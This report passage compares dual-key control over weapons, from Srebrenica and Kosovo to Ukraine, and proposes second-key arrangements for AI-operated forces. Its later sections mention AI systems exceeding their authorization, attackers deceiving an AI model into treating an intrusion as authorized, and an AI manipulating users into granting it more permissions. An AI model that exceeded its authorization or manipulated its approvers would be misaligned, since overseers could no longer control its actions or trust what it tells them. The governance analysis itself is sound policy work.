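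The allies left the weapons alone even before the coded locks were installed, probably because they depended on American protection. Once the locks were in place, the controls may have worked by discouraging anyone from trying to take the weapons.

The host's veto over use has never been tested. Nobody knows whether an Italian government would keep its aircraft at Ghedi on the ground against an American president's wishes during a war, or whether the president would accept its refusal. The nearest evidence comes from conventional operations, in which allies have refused real requests and governments have had to deal with the consequences.

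## What happened when conventional forces needed two approvals?

A second authority refused real requests to attack in Bosnia in the 1990s, over Kosovo in 1999 and, according to unnamed officials, in Ukraine in 2025, and the refusals held. The most damaging refusals came at Srebrenica in July 1995, when United Nations officers turned down several requests for air support before Serb forces took the town. Seven weeks later, the UN and NATO began a three-week air campaign under an arrangement that still had two keys.

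### Two keys over Bosnia

In 1993 the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other Bosnian towns "safe areas" and told its peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, to deter attacks on them. UNPROFOR was too weak to do this alone, so it depended on NATO aircraft. The fullest account of what followed is the UN's *Srebrenica Report* (1999), which Secretary-General Kofi Annan submitted to the General Assembly. Annan had run the UN's peacekeeping department during much of the war, and he accepted that the UN shared responsibility for what happened.

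NATO proposed air strikes in August 1993, when Serb forces were about to cut the last government-held road out of Sarajevo. The UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, supported the idea in principle. But some NATO members wanted NATO to choose the times and places, and his peacekeepers on the ground would suffer any retaliation. Under the arrangement that took shape on 9 August, the secretary-general would authorize the first use of air power. After that, an air strike would need the agreement of both UNPROFOR's commander and the commander of NATO's forces in southern Europe, each with authority from his own organization.

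Close air support and air strikes both needed two approvals, but the UN insisted on distinguishing them. Close air support protected peacekeepers under attack, while air strikes could hit distant targets for a wider military or political purpose.

By July 1995 a request for close air support from the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica took the following route:

1. The battalion commander asked his superiors at the UN's sector headquarters in Tuzla.
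2. Tuzla passed the request to UNPROFOR's headquarters in Sarajevo.
3. Sarajevo sent it, with information on targets, to the UN's headquarters for the whole of the former Yugoslavia, in Zagreb.
4. In Zagreb the Force Commander, the French general Bernard Janvier, advised the secretary-general's special representative, Yasushi Akashi, who approved or refused.
5. The request crossed to NATO's southern commander, who sent aircraft from Italy.

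NATO's chain was shorter because its governments had decided in council in April 1994 that Serb heavy weapons attacking a safe area would be subject to air strikes. That left the southern commander to judge each case. Any of the UN headquarters could stop a request, but only the one in Zagreb could grant it.

The first request came on 12 March 1994, when a Serb tank was firing close to French peacekeepers at Bihać. The slow approval process was the only reason no aircraft attacked.

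A month later, at Goražde, the UN and NATO both gave approval, and NATO aircraft bombed Serb forces on 10 and 11 April. Each time, the shelling of the town stopped. On 14 April the Serbs took about 150 UN personnel hostage, and two days later they shot down a NATO aircraft. NATO officers complained that UNPROFOR had made the pilot fly over a tank several times to confirm that it was attacking. NATO's southern commander then used NATO's veto too, telling the UN that he would approve no more attacks on tactical targets of that kind.

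The hostage-taking was worse in 1995. Early in May, Akashi rejected a request for air strikes from UNPROFOR's commander, the British general Rupert Smith. On 25 and 26 May, he authorized strikes on ammunition bunkers near Pale. The Serbs then shelled Tuzla, killing 71 people, and seized peacekeepers until more than 400 were hostages or trapped. The United Nations later recorded that Akashi instructed Smith to put the security of UN personnel ahead of the mandate for the time being. The last hostages came home on 18 June.

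### Srebrenica, 6 to 11 July

Serb forces attacked the enclave early on 6 July. Between one and two in the afternoon, after tank fire had hit a Dutch observation post, the battalion commander asked for close air support. Headquarters in Tuzla agreed. In Sarajevo, UNPROFOR's chief of staff discouraged the request because he thought it did not meet Janvier's criteria, which allowed air power only as a last resort. Two senior staff officers in Zagreb apparently concurred. According to the United Nations, all four officers who handled the request above the battalion were Dutch, so this was not a case of one country's officers abandoning another's troops.

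On 8 July the commander asked again, and the chief of staff again preferred to withdraw the men from the post. Serb soldiers walked into it at 14:26. That day Boutros-Ghali met Akashi, Janvier and Smith in Geneva to review the whole operation. They did not discuss the attack on Srebrenica, because nobody had told them how serious it was.

When Zagreb did inform them, on the morning of 9 July, Akashi delegated his authority over close air support to Janvier. Later that day an aide told Akashi that Zagreb had received no requests for it, which was technically true because Sarajevo had turned the requests down. By evening the Serbs held 30 Dutch soldiers and were one kilometre from the town. Akashi and Janvier ordered the battalion to block the road and warned the Serbs that an attack on the blocking position would bring NATO aircraft. Sarajevo sent Zagreb a written request, with targets, to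 use if needed.

At about 18:30 on 10 July, Serb infantry appeared above the town. The Dutch fired over their heads, and the battalion commander asked for air support. This time Tuzla and Sarajevo both approved. Aircraft that could fly at night were available within an hour. Janvier had his chief of staff ask the Dutch defence minister for his government's view, and the minister replied that it would accept whatever Janvier decided, even if the Serbs retaliated against the Dutch hostages. Janvier decided to wait because it was dark, the situation was confused, and he thought the Dutch soldiers could stop infantry better than aircraft could. The battalion commander had himself sent word that air support would not be useful that night, but that he wanted it ready by six the next morning.

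The next day went as follows:

| Time on 11 July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 04:00 | Tuzla tells the battalion that NATO planes will be over 40 targets at 06:50 |
| 06:00 | NATO aircraft are in the air, waiting for a request |
| 07:00 | Dutch soldiers are in their bunkers, waiting for air strikes |
| 07:45 | The battalion learns that no strikes are coming and apparently sends a request |
| About 10:00 | A request reaches Sarajevo, which asks for more targets |
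| About 11:00 | The request reaches Zagreb, and the Serbs resume their attack |
| 12:17 | Akashi approves |
| 14:07 | A Serb flag goes up at the southern end of the town |
| 14:40 | Two NATO aircraft drop two bombs |

For the first hours of that morning, the soldiers in Srebrenica and their superiors were waiting for each other to act. The soldiers believed that the strikes would come unless the Serbs withdrew, while their superiors believed that the strikes would come only if the Serbs attacked and the battalion asked for help. The orders had gone by telephone, and nobody kept an official record of them.

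Paperwork may have added another half hour of delay. By some accounts an officer in Tuzla thought the request was incomplete or on the wrong form, and by others the fax line was down. The new request turned out to be unnecessary, because Akashi and Janvier, in Zagreb, regarded the form of 9 July as a standing request and signed that one. Meanwhile the aircraft had gone back to Italy to refuel.

After the two bombs fell, the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the crowd of refugees. The Dutch defence minister telephoned Akashi to ask him to stop the air attacks, and Akashi did. The Netherlands had no key under the 1993 agreement, but in practice it had one because the Serbs held its soldiers.

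By the UN's count, officers at various levels turned down at least three Dutch requests, and possibly five, before the town fell. Serb forces then murdered thousands of men and boys. In November 1999 the Red Cross was still looking for 7,336 people from Srebrenica.

### Moving the UN key

Ministers from the countries most involved met in London on 21 July. They reached no real consensus, and Russia objected to the conclusions, but the British chairman announced that an attack on Goražde would meet a "substantial and decisive response". The statement did not settle who would decide whether such an attack had begun.

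Three days later Presidents Bill Clinton and Jacques Chirac discussed this by telephone (Clinton Library, 1995). Chirac agreed that the decision should no longer need the approval of Boutros-Ghali and Akashi, but he wanted it to go to Janvier, who was French and Smith's superior, rather than to Smith.

On 25 July NATO's council authorized air strikes to defend Goražde for as long as the NATO and UN military commanders jointly judged them necessary, and on 1 August it extended the authorization to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihać. Planners drew up a graduated "menu" of targets in advance, according to The Independent. Akashi complained that the decision made air strikes practically automatic. Boutros-Ghali overruled him and delegated the UN's authority to Janvier.

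This took the key away from the UN's political officials. Florence Hartmann, quoted in the FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone*, says their control began with a special measure in late May 1995. But Akashi had already rejected Smith's request for air strikes earlier that month.

On 28 August a mortar round killed 37 people in a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away on personal business, so his key had passed temporarily to Smith, although Chirac had not wanted Smith to have it. Smith decided to use it, but first he had to get a detachment of peacekeepers from Goražde out through Serb-held territory. He telephoned the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, to make sure they could leave, but did not tell him that UN experts had traced the round to the Serbs. He was also deliberately vague with the press. The detachment crossed the border that evening, and Smith turned his key at about eight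 o'clock. The United Nations recorded that he consulted neither his superiors nor any government that had supplied troops. Officials in New York learned of it six hours later.

Operation Deliberate Force began at 03:00 on 30 August with NATO bombs and 600 rounds from UN artillery. According to *Operation Deliberate Force*, an account on a private website, a joint UN and NATO board had approved the targets for planning. The two commanders had agreed that the strikes would continue until both judged that the threat to Sarajevo was over. A UN commander who wanted to stop therefore could not have ended the campaign without NATO's agreement. Akashi told the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, that UN officials were in no position to stop it.

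The campaign lasted three weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Deliberate Force* (1997). The Serbs shot down a French aircraft but retaliated only lightly against the peacekeepers. The warring sides made peace before the end of the year, though a Croatian offensive that summer and American diplomacy also pushed the Serbs towards it.

### How much did the dual key cause?

Admiral Leighton Smith, who commanded NATO's forces in Bosnia, blamed Srebrenica on the UN, which held the other key. According to RFE/RL (1996), he told Reuters that he had telephoned UN commanders over several days to ask for air strikes and that the UN had blocked them. His account fits the timetable, but he had an obvious interest in blaming the UN.

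The early refusals may have mattered most. Serb documents suggest that the attack at first had limited aims, and that the Serbs decided to take the whole enclave only after advancing more easily than expected. Bombing on 6 or 8 July might have changed that decision. By 11 July, the hours lost in the UN chain of command probably made little difference, although nobody can be sure.

However, the requests refused on 6 and 8 July never reached NATO. UN officers turned down UN soldiers under the UN's own rules, and could have done the same if the UN had owned the aircraft. The fault lay partly in the number of levels in the UN's own chain of command, and partly in the rule that Sarajevo did not pass on requests it refused. As a result, Akashi, Janvier and the officials briefing the Security Council did not know that the requests had been made.

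It is also unclear whether NATO would have acted if it had held the only key. Britain and France had the largest contingents in UNPROFOR and sat on NATO's council. The former Dutch prime minister Wim Kok said at a conference that nobody had told him of a decision by the United States, Britain and France to pause the bombing that June (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). The records of the leaders' telephone calls were still classified. The UN investigated a different rumour, that Janvier had promised Mladić an end to air attacks in return for the hostages, and found no evidence for it. The National Security Archive concludes that divisions within Clinton's government and among the allies made the UN's inaction possible.

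The peacekeepers' weakness explains much of the caution. The Security Council had authorized 7,600 extra troops for the safe areas, but seven months later fewer than 3,000 had arrived. The Dutch blocking position consisted of about 50 soldiers and six armoured vehicles. Such a force couldn't hold ground, and the Serbs could take its soldiers hostage wherever they were posted.

The dual key was still in place when the bombing went ahead in August, which is the strongest evidence against blaming it for the earlier inaction. By then governments had agreed on what they would bomb and why, the UN had spent two months pulling its troops out of exposed positions, and the man who happened to hold the UN key wanted to use it. Rupert Smith said at the same conference that soldiers and politicians had not managed to work together until that month. The second key mostly gave effect to a reluctance that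 already existed. It did some harm of its own through delay and confusion, and each refusal the Serbs could see made the next threat less credible, a drawback that a veto also has in nuclear planning.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without seeking UN approval, but its own members could still object to particular targets. American commanders complained about France. How many other governments reviewed targets, and how closely, is less well documented.

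Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told a Senate committee that October that he would have gone for "the head of the snake" in Belgrade on the first night. He complained that France flew less than 8 per cent of the strikes but had a veto over targets, according to RFE/RL. He blamed Washington as much as Paris, because American leaders had not pressed the French to give way. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, agreed that more American pressure on the allies and a more decisive use of force would have shortened the war.

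One refusal did clear military harm. General John Jumper, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, said that the air operations centre never got NATO's political clearance to attack the most troublesome early warning radars in Montenegro. As a result, the Serbs knew most of the time when attacks were coming. *Friction and Operational Problems*, a study of the campaign, also describes many lost chances to hit mobile air defences, because pilots needed the operations centre's approval before attacking a target that had just appeared. But that approval came from within NATO's own military command, so it would have been just as slow without an allied veto.

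The campaign grew despite the vetoes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* reports an average of 92 strike sorties a day in the first month and more than 300 in the next two weeks, against up to 80 targets. No government could have debated each target at length, so most must have been approved with little or no political argument.

The commanders and their political superiors drew different lessons. Short, in *Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, called the result "victory by happenstance more than victory by design" because people other than professional soldiers had picked the targets. Two Pentagon leaders quoted in a later *Washington Watch* column said NATO's solidarity helped settle the crisis. Both views could be right, since Short was judging how efficiently NATO used its bombs, and an alliance that overrode France on targets might have had less solidarity to rely on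 in the eleventh week.

### Ukraine's long-range missiles

Ukraine has the launchers, crews and missiles, but has needed its suppliers' permission to fire some of the missiles into Russia. Late in his term, President Joe Biden allowed Ukraine to strike inside Russia with ATACMS, an American ballistic missile. Donald Trump said publicly he disagreed "very vehemently" with that decision. But on 21 August 2025 he criticized Biden for not letting Ukraine "fight back, only defend", as the Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon has quietly barred Ukrainian long-range strikes in Russia with US missiles* recounts.

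Those statements are on the record, but the following account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper reported on 23 August 2025 that the Pentagon had been using an unannounced review to block ATACMS strikes inside Russia since late spring. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had designed the procedure, and only the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, could approve a strike. Ukraine had asked at least once and was refused, according to Hlushchenko (2025), in *Pentagon has been blocking Ukraine from long-range strikes on Russia for months*. Many outlets carried the story, but they relied on the *Journal*'s sources, so their reports are not separate confirmation.

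White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt neither confirmed nor clearly denied the review. She said there had been "no change in military posture" and that Hegseth was working "in lockstep" with Trump, according to Worthy News' *Pentagon Secretly Restricts Ukraine's Use of U.S. Long-Range Missiles, WSJ Reports*.

Some time after September 2025, two American officials told the *Journal* that the authority to approve strikes had returned to the US military's European Command. They said that no strikes had been approved under Hegseth's review, but some had been approved since the change. To Vima's *U.S. Lifts Key Restriction on Ukraine's Use of Western Long-Range Missiles* reports their account. If it is right, the Americans did what the UN had done in 1995 and moved the key from a political official to a military command, though Ukraine still needed American approval.

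The review reportedly covered Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile too, because Ukraine used American targeting data to aim it. Even if Britain gave Ukraine a missile and permission to fire it, the United States could prevent the shot by withholding the data. This is the same kind of practical veto that Belgium has over its F-16s, except that here the keyholder withholds information.

The American veto was also limited, because the United States could stop Ukraine from using its most powerful weapons against a given target but could not rule out every other way of hitting it. Ukraine kept attacking Russian oil refineries and power installations with drones and a few missiles it made itself.

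### The cases side by side

| Case | Decisions needed | Time available | If nobody answered | Second keyholder's people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srebrenica, July 1995 | One for each request | Hours, or minutes for soldiers under fire | No attack | Yes, lightly armed peacekeepers, 30 of them already captive |
| Deliberate Force, August 1995 | One to start and one to stop | About nine hours from the mortar attack to the UN's decision | No attack before the start, and no halt after it | Fewer, once the last troops had left Goražde |
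| Kosovo, 1999 | Potentially one for each sensitive target | Days for buildings, minutes for mobile radars | The target stayed off the list and the campaign went on | Aircrew |
| Ukraine, 2025 (as reported) | One for each strike inside Russia | Depended on the target | No strike with that missile | None in the fighting |

Keyholders were quick to refuse when their people were at risk. Akashi put the peacekeepers' safety above their mandate in May 1995, NATO's commander restricted his aircraft after losing one, and the Dutch minister asked for a halt when his soldiers were in danger. Diplomatic interests can also be enough to make a keyholder refuse. The American government apparently refused Ukraine for months while Trump was seeking an opening to Moscow, even though it had no soldiers in the fighting.

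Time mattered less than the number of separate decisions. Rupert Smith had most of a day in August and needed to persuade only NATO's commander, and only once. The Dutch battalion had to start again with each request, and the situation changed faster than messages could be passed along. A country hosting American nuclear bombs is closer to Smith's position, since it would probably face one major decision after days of visible preparation. An AI-operated force could face many decisions within seconds, which would put it much further from Smith's position than the Dutch were.

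In almost every case, silence counted as a refusal. This rule is safer for nuclear weapons, because an unused bomb kills nobody. At Srebrenica, it let the attackers continue while UN officers rejected requests for air support or took hours to pass them on. For Operation Deliberate Force, the two keyholders reversed the rule by agreeing beforehand on the trigger, the targets and the conditions for stopping. In exchange, the UN gave up most of its control over individual strikes, and its officials in New York began to worry about this within days.

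## What would a second key control in an AI-operated force?

A second key would work best on decisions made before the fighting: whether to switch the force on, where and for how long it may operate, and what it may attack. These decisions are few, and a keyholder would usually have hours or days to make them, as a country hosting American nuclear bombs would. Requiring a second key for every shot would give more exact control, but a large AI-operated force could fire faster than people could check. Any key that depends on a radio link needs a rule for what the force does when the link fails.

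### A bomb and a force

A nuclear bomb can't be used until someone unlocks it, and it can be used only once, so each keyholder has one decision to make. But an AI-operated force may keep moving, searching and shooting for days. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, describe groups of drones that coordinate, share data and adapt to threats in real time. They expect that loitering munitions, which circle an area looking for a target, may come to change targets as the battle changes. A keyholder might want a say in each change of target.

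An AI-operated force also needs a default behavior for when nobody is giving it orders. A locked bomb is harmless if left alone, but an aircraft that loses its communications link must still fly somewhere, and an armed vehicle that stops on a road may fall into enemy hands.

The lock on a modern bomb is part of the weapon, but an AI-operated force runs on software that its owner may replace every few weeks, and one update could remove the consent requirement from every vehicle. A keyholder would need a veto over updates, or at least a reliable way to detect them. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a system that would tie each military machine's legal review to a registered version of its software. If a later check found an unauthorized change, the machine could lose its authority to act. Unlike a bomb, a properly authorized AI system may still exceed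 its authorization, as published incidents cited in the paper show.

A government holding the second key can withdraw its consent while an AI-operated force is still fighting, an advantage it doesn't have once a bomb has exploded.

The host's biggest loss is its practical veto. If an ally stationed uncrewed aircraft at Kleine Brogel and ran them from abroad, Belgium would have no pilots to keep on the ground. It could still close the runway or cut off the fuel, but then it would be obstructing an ally. Automation therefore prevents the host from refusing simply by doing nothing, unless the designers build the force so that it cannot operate without the host's consent.

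Most discussion of human control concerns something weaker than a key. A 2023 US Defense Department directive, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), gives a widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon as a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this includes weapons whose operators can override them. Such a weapon fires unless someone objects in time, whereas a weapon under a key doesn't fire until someone agrees.

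American doctrine may be moving towards overrides. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, and in the new text it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems for all the American armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command was still taking shape in December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the next steps. It is easier to build consent rules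 into such a force now than to add them later.

### Five places for a key

A second authority could hold a key at any of five points. The frequencies and times in this table are rough judgements, because the actual values would depend on the force and the war.

| Where the key applies | How often | Time to decide | What the keyholder must see | What happens without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
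| Activation | Once per deployment, and again after major software changes | Days or weeks | The software version, test results and chain of command | The force stays off |
| Leaving base | Each sortie or dispersal | Hours, or minutes under attack | Numbers, weapons and destination | The force stays at its base |
| Area and duration of a mission | Perhaps several times a day | Hours, less in an emergency | A map, the purpose, and any civilians or other forces nearby | The mission does not start, or ends when its time runs out |
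| Permitted target classes | Once per campaign or mission, with later changes | Hours or days | Definitions, exceptions and the software's error rates | The force may not attack that class |
| Each weapon release | Up to thousands an hour | Seconds | The target, its surroundings and the reason for attacking it | The weapon does not fire |

Activating the force is the closest equivalent to unlocking a bomb. Except in a surprise attack, the keyholder has plenty of time to decide, and leaving the force off does no harm. But a government that has a key only at this point can decide whether the force fights, but not how. Its consent should also apply only to a particular version of the software, or the owner could get approval for a cautious system and then install an aggressive one.

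Requiring a second key before the force can leave its base raises the problem that divided Britain and the United States over cruise missiles in 1983, because a force that has to wait for permission to leave is an easy target. One compromise would be to treat the force like the bombers of 1958 and let it leave on its owner's orders, but not cross a specified line until both governments agreed. An uncrewed aircraft could compare its position with the line and turn back by itself if it had a position fix that an enemy couldn't falsify.

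Limits on a mission's area and duration let the keyholder make one decision that covers many later ones. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with an unarmed search and rescue drone that they expect to lose its link during a fictional military exercise in the mountains. The drone receives its rules before launch, and a dedicated onboard chip checks each manoeuvre against them, even without a connection. For military missions in general, they propose fixing the area, period and classes of target in advance, so that the machine's authority ends at those limits even if its commander can't reach it. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, so this is a sketch of how an armed force might work.

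A government that consents to attacks on a class of targets, such as air defence radars, is agreeing to attacks on whatever the software identifies as one, so it needs to know how often the software is wrong and what it tends to mistake for a radar. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that some anti-radar and anti-ship missiles have long made the final choice of target within narrow limits that people set. A key for each class would resemble the French veto over targets in Kosovo, but the keyholder would give up the ability France had to object to a particular building, in order to gain time.

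A key on each release is the most precise of the five. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), companies already sell civilian AI tools with similar gates, which can hold up an individual action until someone approves it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stopping for every sensitive action would make long tasks impractically slow, and suggests letting AI agents act tentatively and undoing the action if the approver refuses. A force could use this method to move a drone towards a possible target while it waits for an answer, but not to fire, because nobody can undo a missile strike.

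Blycha and colleagues try to keep the precision without the delay. For certain kinds of engagement, several designated officers would each have their own approval system, holding part of a cryptographic credential. The weapon could fire only if enough of those systems approved and combined their parts. The systems would apply rules the officers had set earlier, so approval could happen at machine speed. This might stop one faulty or hacked component from authorizing force. But the officers would not judge each shot, and if they all answered to the same commander, the arrangement would be closer to the two-person rule than to dual-key control.

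### Illustration: a thousand releases an hour

Suppose an AI-operated force generates 1,000 weapon-release requests an hour and each keyholder spends 30 seconds on each one. That is 30,000 seconds of work an hour, so each keyholder needs at least nine people reviewing requests at any time. Even if no one takes a break, covering a full day requires 27 eight-hour shifts per keyholder, or 54 for both.

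A large military could find those people, but it would have more trouble handling requests that arrive unevenly. If 100 came at once, nine reviewers would need six minutes to review them, and by then many targets would have moved. Thirty seconds may also be too short to tell a military truck from a civilian one. A reviewer who has approved several hundred sound requests will probably approve the next one too.

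A keyholder could review only the most dangerous releases. Burak Oktenli, writing in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point, suggests that an AI system could gather data or change position on its own but would need a human's approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. If one release in 50 needed approval, a keyholder would get 20 requests an hour, which would give a single reviewer three minutes for each. The software would then determine which strikes a human sees, so the keyholder would have to test that sorting as carefully as the targeting.

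There is also a case for exempting some weapons from the second key. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to fire, and firing it is unlikely to draw anyone into a war. Canada accepted a similar argument in 1965, when it gave up its veto over the emergency use of air defence weapons.

### Does approval of the final strike come too late?

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University call the usual answer to worries about military AI, that no machine should kill without a human's approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a human decides whether to approve a strike, they argue, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving a narrow set of choices. But if people had to approve every earlier step, the force would lose the speed that makes AI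 attractive.

This is a change of emphasis from the previous year. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) wanted immediate human approval for choosing and engaging targets, and more freedom for AI in tasks such as sorting intelligence. They accepted that requiring approval would cause some delay, but thought better judgement was worth it.

Oktenli's article supports the newer argument. An AI system's steps may each look harmless, such as moving to a location, scanning an object or opening something, but together cause serious harm. A keyholder who checked them one at a time could miss their combined effect.

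The argument is convincing against relying on a final key alone. A last-moment refusal still spares the target, but by then the enemy may have seen the force approach and prepared to fire first, which makes refusing more dangerous. Thor had a mild version of this problem, since its two keys controlled the launch and not the preparations. A final key is still useful because its holder can see what is in front of the weapon, which nobody knew when the mission began. So a key on the mission and a key on the most dangerous releases would guard against different mistakes.

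Annett and Giordano would build the commander's intentions into the software as constraints and weights that shape the machine's behaviour throughout a mission. This may help a commander control his own force, but it would not give another government a key. The owner writes the software and can rewrite it, so to share control, an ally would have to inspect the code and be able to block changes.

Oktenli would put the check on permission outside the AI system, preferably in hardware that the AI does not control. One of his reasons is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers convinced an AI model that a real intrusion was an authorized defensive exercise. The same deception can defeat a safeguard inside the model. An outside check is also better suited to a second key, because another authority could hold it without understanding or even seeing how the AI works. That authority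 would still need trustworthy information about what the machine was about to do.

### When the link fails

An enemy that knew a force needed regular consent would try to jam its communications. The owner and the keyholder therefore have to decide beforehand what the force will do when it receives no signal.

Oktenli would make the system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization did not arrive in time. This is the safest rule for bystanders, and it preserves the keyholder's veto. But it also lets an enemy stop the force from acting by jamming its communications. If the force is protecting a town, the people there are left undefended when authorization doesn't arrive, as they were at Srebrenica.

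The force could instead continue within the limits of its current mission. The enemy then gains much less from jamming, but the keyholder can't withdraw its consent while the link is down. In the system that Blycha and colleagues propose, a withdrawal takes effect only when the link returns. An owner who wanted to escape a veto could switch off the link and blame the enemy. Militaries are likely to prefer a force that continues. *Stop Saying "AI"* reports that some companies and countries want limited autonomy as an answer to electronic interference.

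A compromise would let the force defend itself but not attack. However, a force close to the enemy will soon have some reason to defend itself, and its software would have to judge what counts as an attack.

When a keyholder is merely slow, the request could go to someone more senior. Under Hegseth's September 2026 memo on approving counter-drone equipment, applicants must notify the secretary's front office if an office has not answered a request within 30 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memo covers fielding equipment and does not change the rules for using it in operations. With a second key, the keyholder's government would keep its veto if unanswered requests went to one of its own more senior officials, but if they went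 to the force's owner, it would have a veto only when it answered quickly.

Consent that expires unless the keyholder renews it solves part of the problem. The keyholder gives the force permission for a fixed time, which the force checks against its own clock. When the time runs out, the permission lapses even if nobody can reach the force. *AI Security Priorities* describes a similar trade-off in civilian computing, where some cryptographic permissions work without contacting a central server but are harder to revoke. An expiry date limits how long such a permission can do harm if nobody revokes it.

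If the permission lasts $L$ minutes and the keyholder renews it every $r$ minutes, a force that loses its link keeps its authority for between $L-r$ and $L$ minutes. A 15-minute permission renewed every five minutes would therefore last between 10 and 15 minutes after the link was lost. At 1,000 releases an hour, the force could fire up to 250 weapons after the keyholder had decided to stop it. A two-minute permission would cut this to about 33, but an enemy could then disarm the force with two minutes of jamming. Every choice of $L$ involves this tradeoff, because the force receives no renewal whether the keyholder refuses to send one or the message is blocked.

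How long each permission should last would depend on the mission. An armed drone over a city might need a new one every few minutes, while an underwater vehicle that rarely communicates might need one that lasts for days but allows it to attack very few targets.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for AI chips that would fall to 1 per cent of their normal performance when their licence expired. A data centre could cope with that, but an aircraft needs its computers to land. In an AI-operated force, expiry should therefore remove a machine's permission to attack but leave it able to return home.

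### Illustration: two keys, or two of three

Suppose that each keyholder approves 95 per cent of justified orders and 10 per cent of wrongful ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If each keyholder has a chance $p$ of approving an order, the chance that it passes is $p^2$ when both of two keyholders must agree, and $3p^2(1-p)+p^3$ when any two of three are enough.

| Rule | Justified orders that pass | Wrongful orders that pass |
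|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 95% | 10% |
| Both of two | 90.25% | 1% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 2.8% |

Requiring two keys stops nine-tenths of the wrongful orders that a single keyholder would let through, but it nearly doubles the share of justified orders that fail. Requiring any two of three keys does better than a single keyholder on both counts, and it still works if jamming cuts off one keyholder.

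But under the two-of-three rule, no keyholder has a veto. If a government wanted a key so that it could stay out of someone else's war, the other two keyholders could outvote it. The rule makes sense if the aim is to catch errors and everyone involved wants roughly the same thing. A host with its own interests to protect needs a key that the others can't act without.

All these figures depend on independence, which shared AI advice could easily destroy. Suppose both keyholders use the same AI adviser, and for 5 per cent of wrongful orders it mistakenly recommends approval and they both follow it. Each keyholder also approves about 5.3 per cent of the remaining wrongful orders through mistakes of its own, so each still approves 10 per cent overall and looks as careful as before. But the chance that both approve a wrongful order is now

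$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 \approx 0.053,$$

or 5.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Adding more keyholders would hardly help, because the adviser's 5 per cent gets past all of them.

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 requests each hour in the earlier illustration are wrongful. Two independent keyholders would approve about one wrongful request every ten hours and block about 97 justified requests an hour. With the shared adviser, they would approve a wrongful request about every two hours.

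The force's own AI would be the worst adviser to the keyholders. If it wrote the summary they all read, the system asking for permission would also supply the reasons to grant it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that a highly capable AI system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more permissions. Even without manipulation, a sensor that misidentified a bus as a missile launcher would mislead every keyholder who relied on it. Keyholders would be more independent if they had their own sensors and analysts and bought their AI from different suppliers, though those systems may still make some of the same mistakes.

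### The permissive action link as a model for AI

The idea of applying nuclear locks to AI is older than the current plans for autonomous forces. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggested modifying AI chips so that a large training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, could start only if several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and some might have a veto.

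They cited the permissive action link (PAL) as a precedent and described it as requiring several authorized people to unlock a weapon. That is a little misleading, because one authority can control a PAL's code. Thor would have been a better precedent for what they had in mind.

Sastry and colleagues called the proposal speculative and thought that only extreme risks might justify it. They noted that it could stop one reckless party from acting alone, but would also give a great deal of power to everyone with a veto. They also worried about secrecy, because keyholders can't judge a training run without details that its developer may want to hide. An armed force would have the same problem with its targets and intelligence sources. They suggested research into zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof might show that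 a mission plan kept to agreed limits, but it probably couldn't show that attacking was wise.

A training run should be easier to put under joint control than an armed force. Its owner plans it long in advance and starts it once, and if approval doesn't come, the chips sit idle. Ansari reviews several proposals for joint control of training runs, including one in which chips would need operating licences from all or most of a group of governments. Even so, he found no prototype of multiparty control and gave it his lowest rating for feasibility. Nobody had settled who would choose the signatories, how they would manage the keys, how much delay they would add, or what would happen if one of them didn't respond. He also expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets someone else switch off their chips.

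Companies have made more progress with controls inside a single organization. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules to protect the most advanced AI models against theft and sabotage by governments. Two authorized people would have to approve sensitive operations on those models, and the software could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic secret between them. The US government standard that the draft builds on suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. Because both people would work under the same organization's rules, this is still the two-person rule and would not restrain the organization's leaders.

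## Could allies hold vetoes over each other's AI-operated forces?

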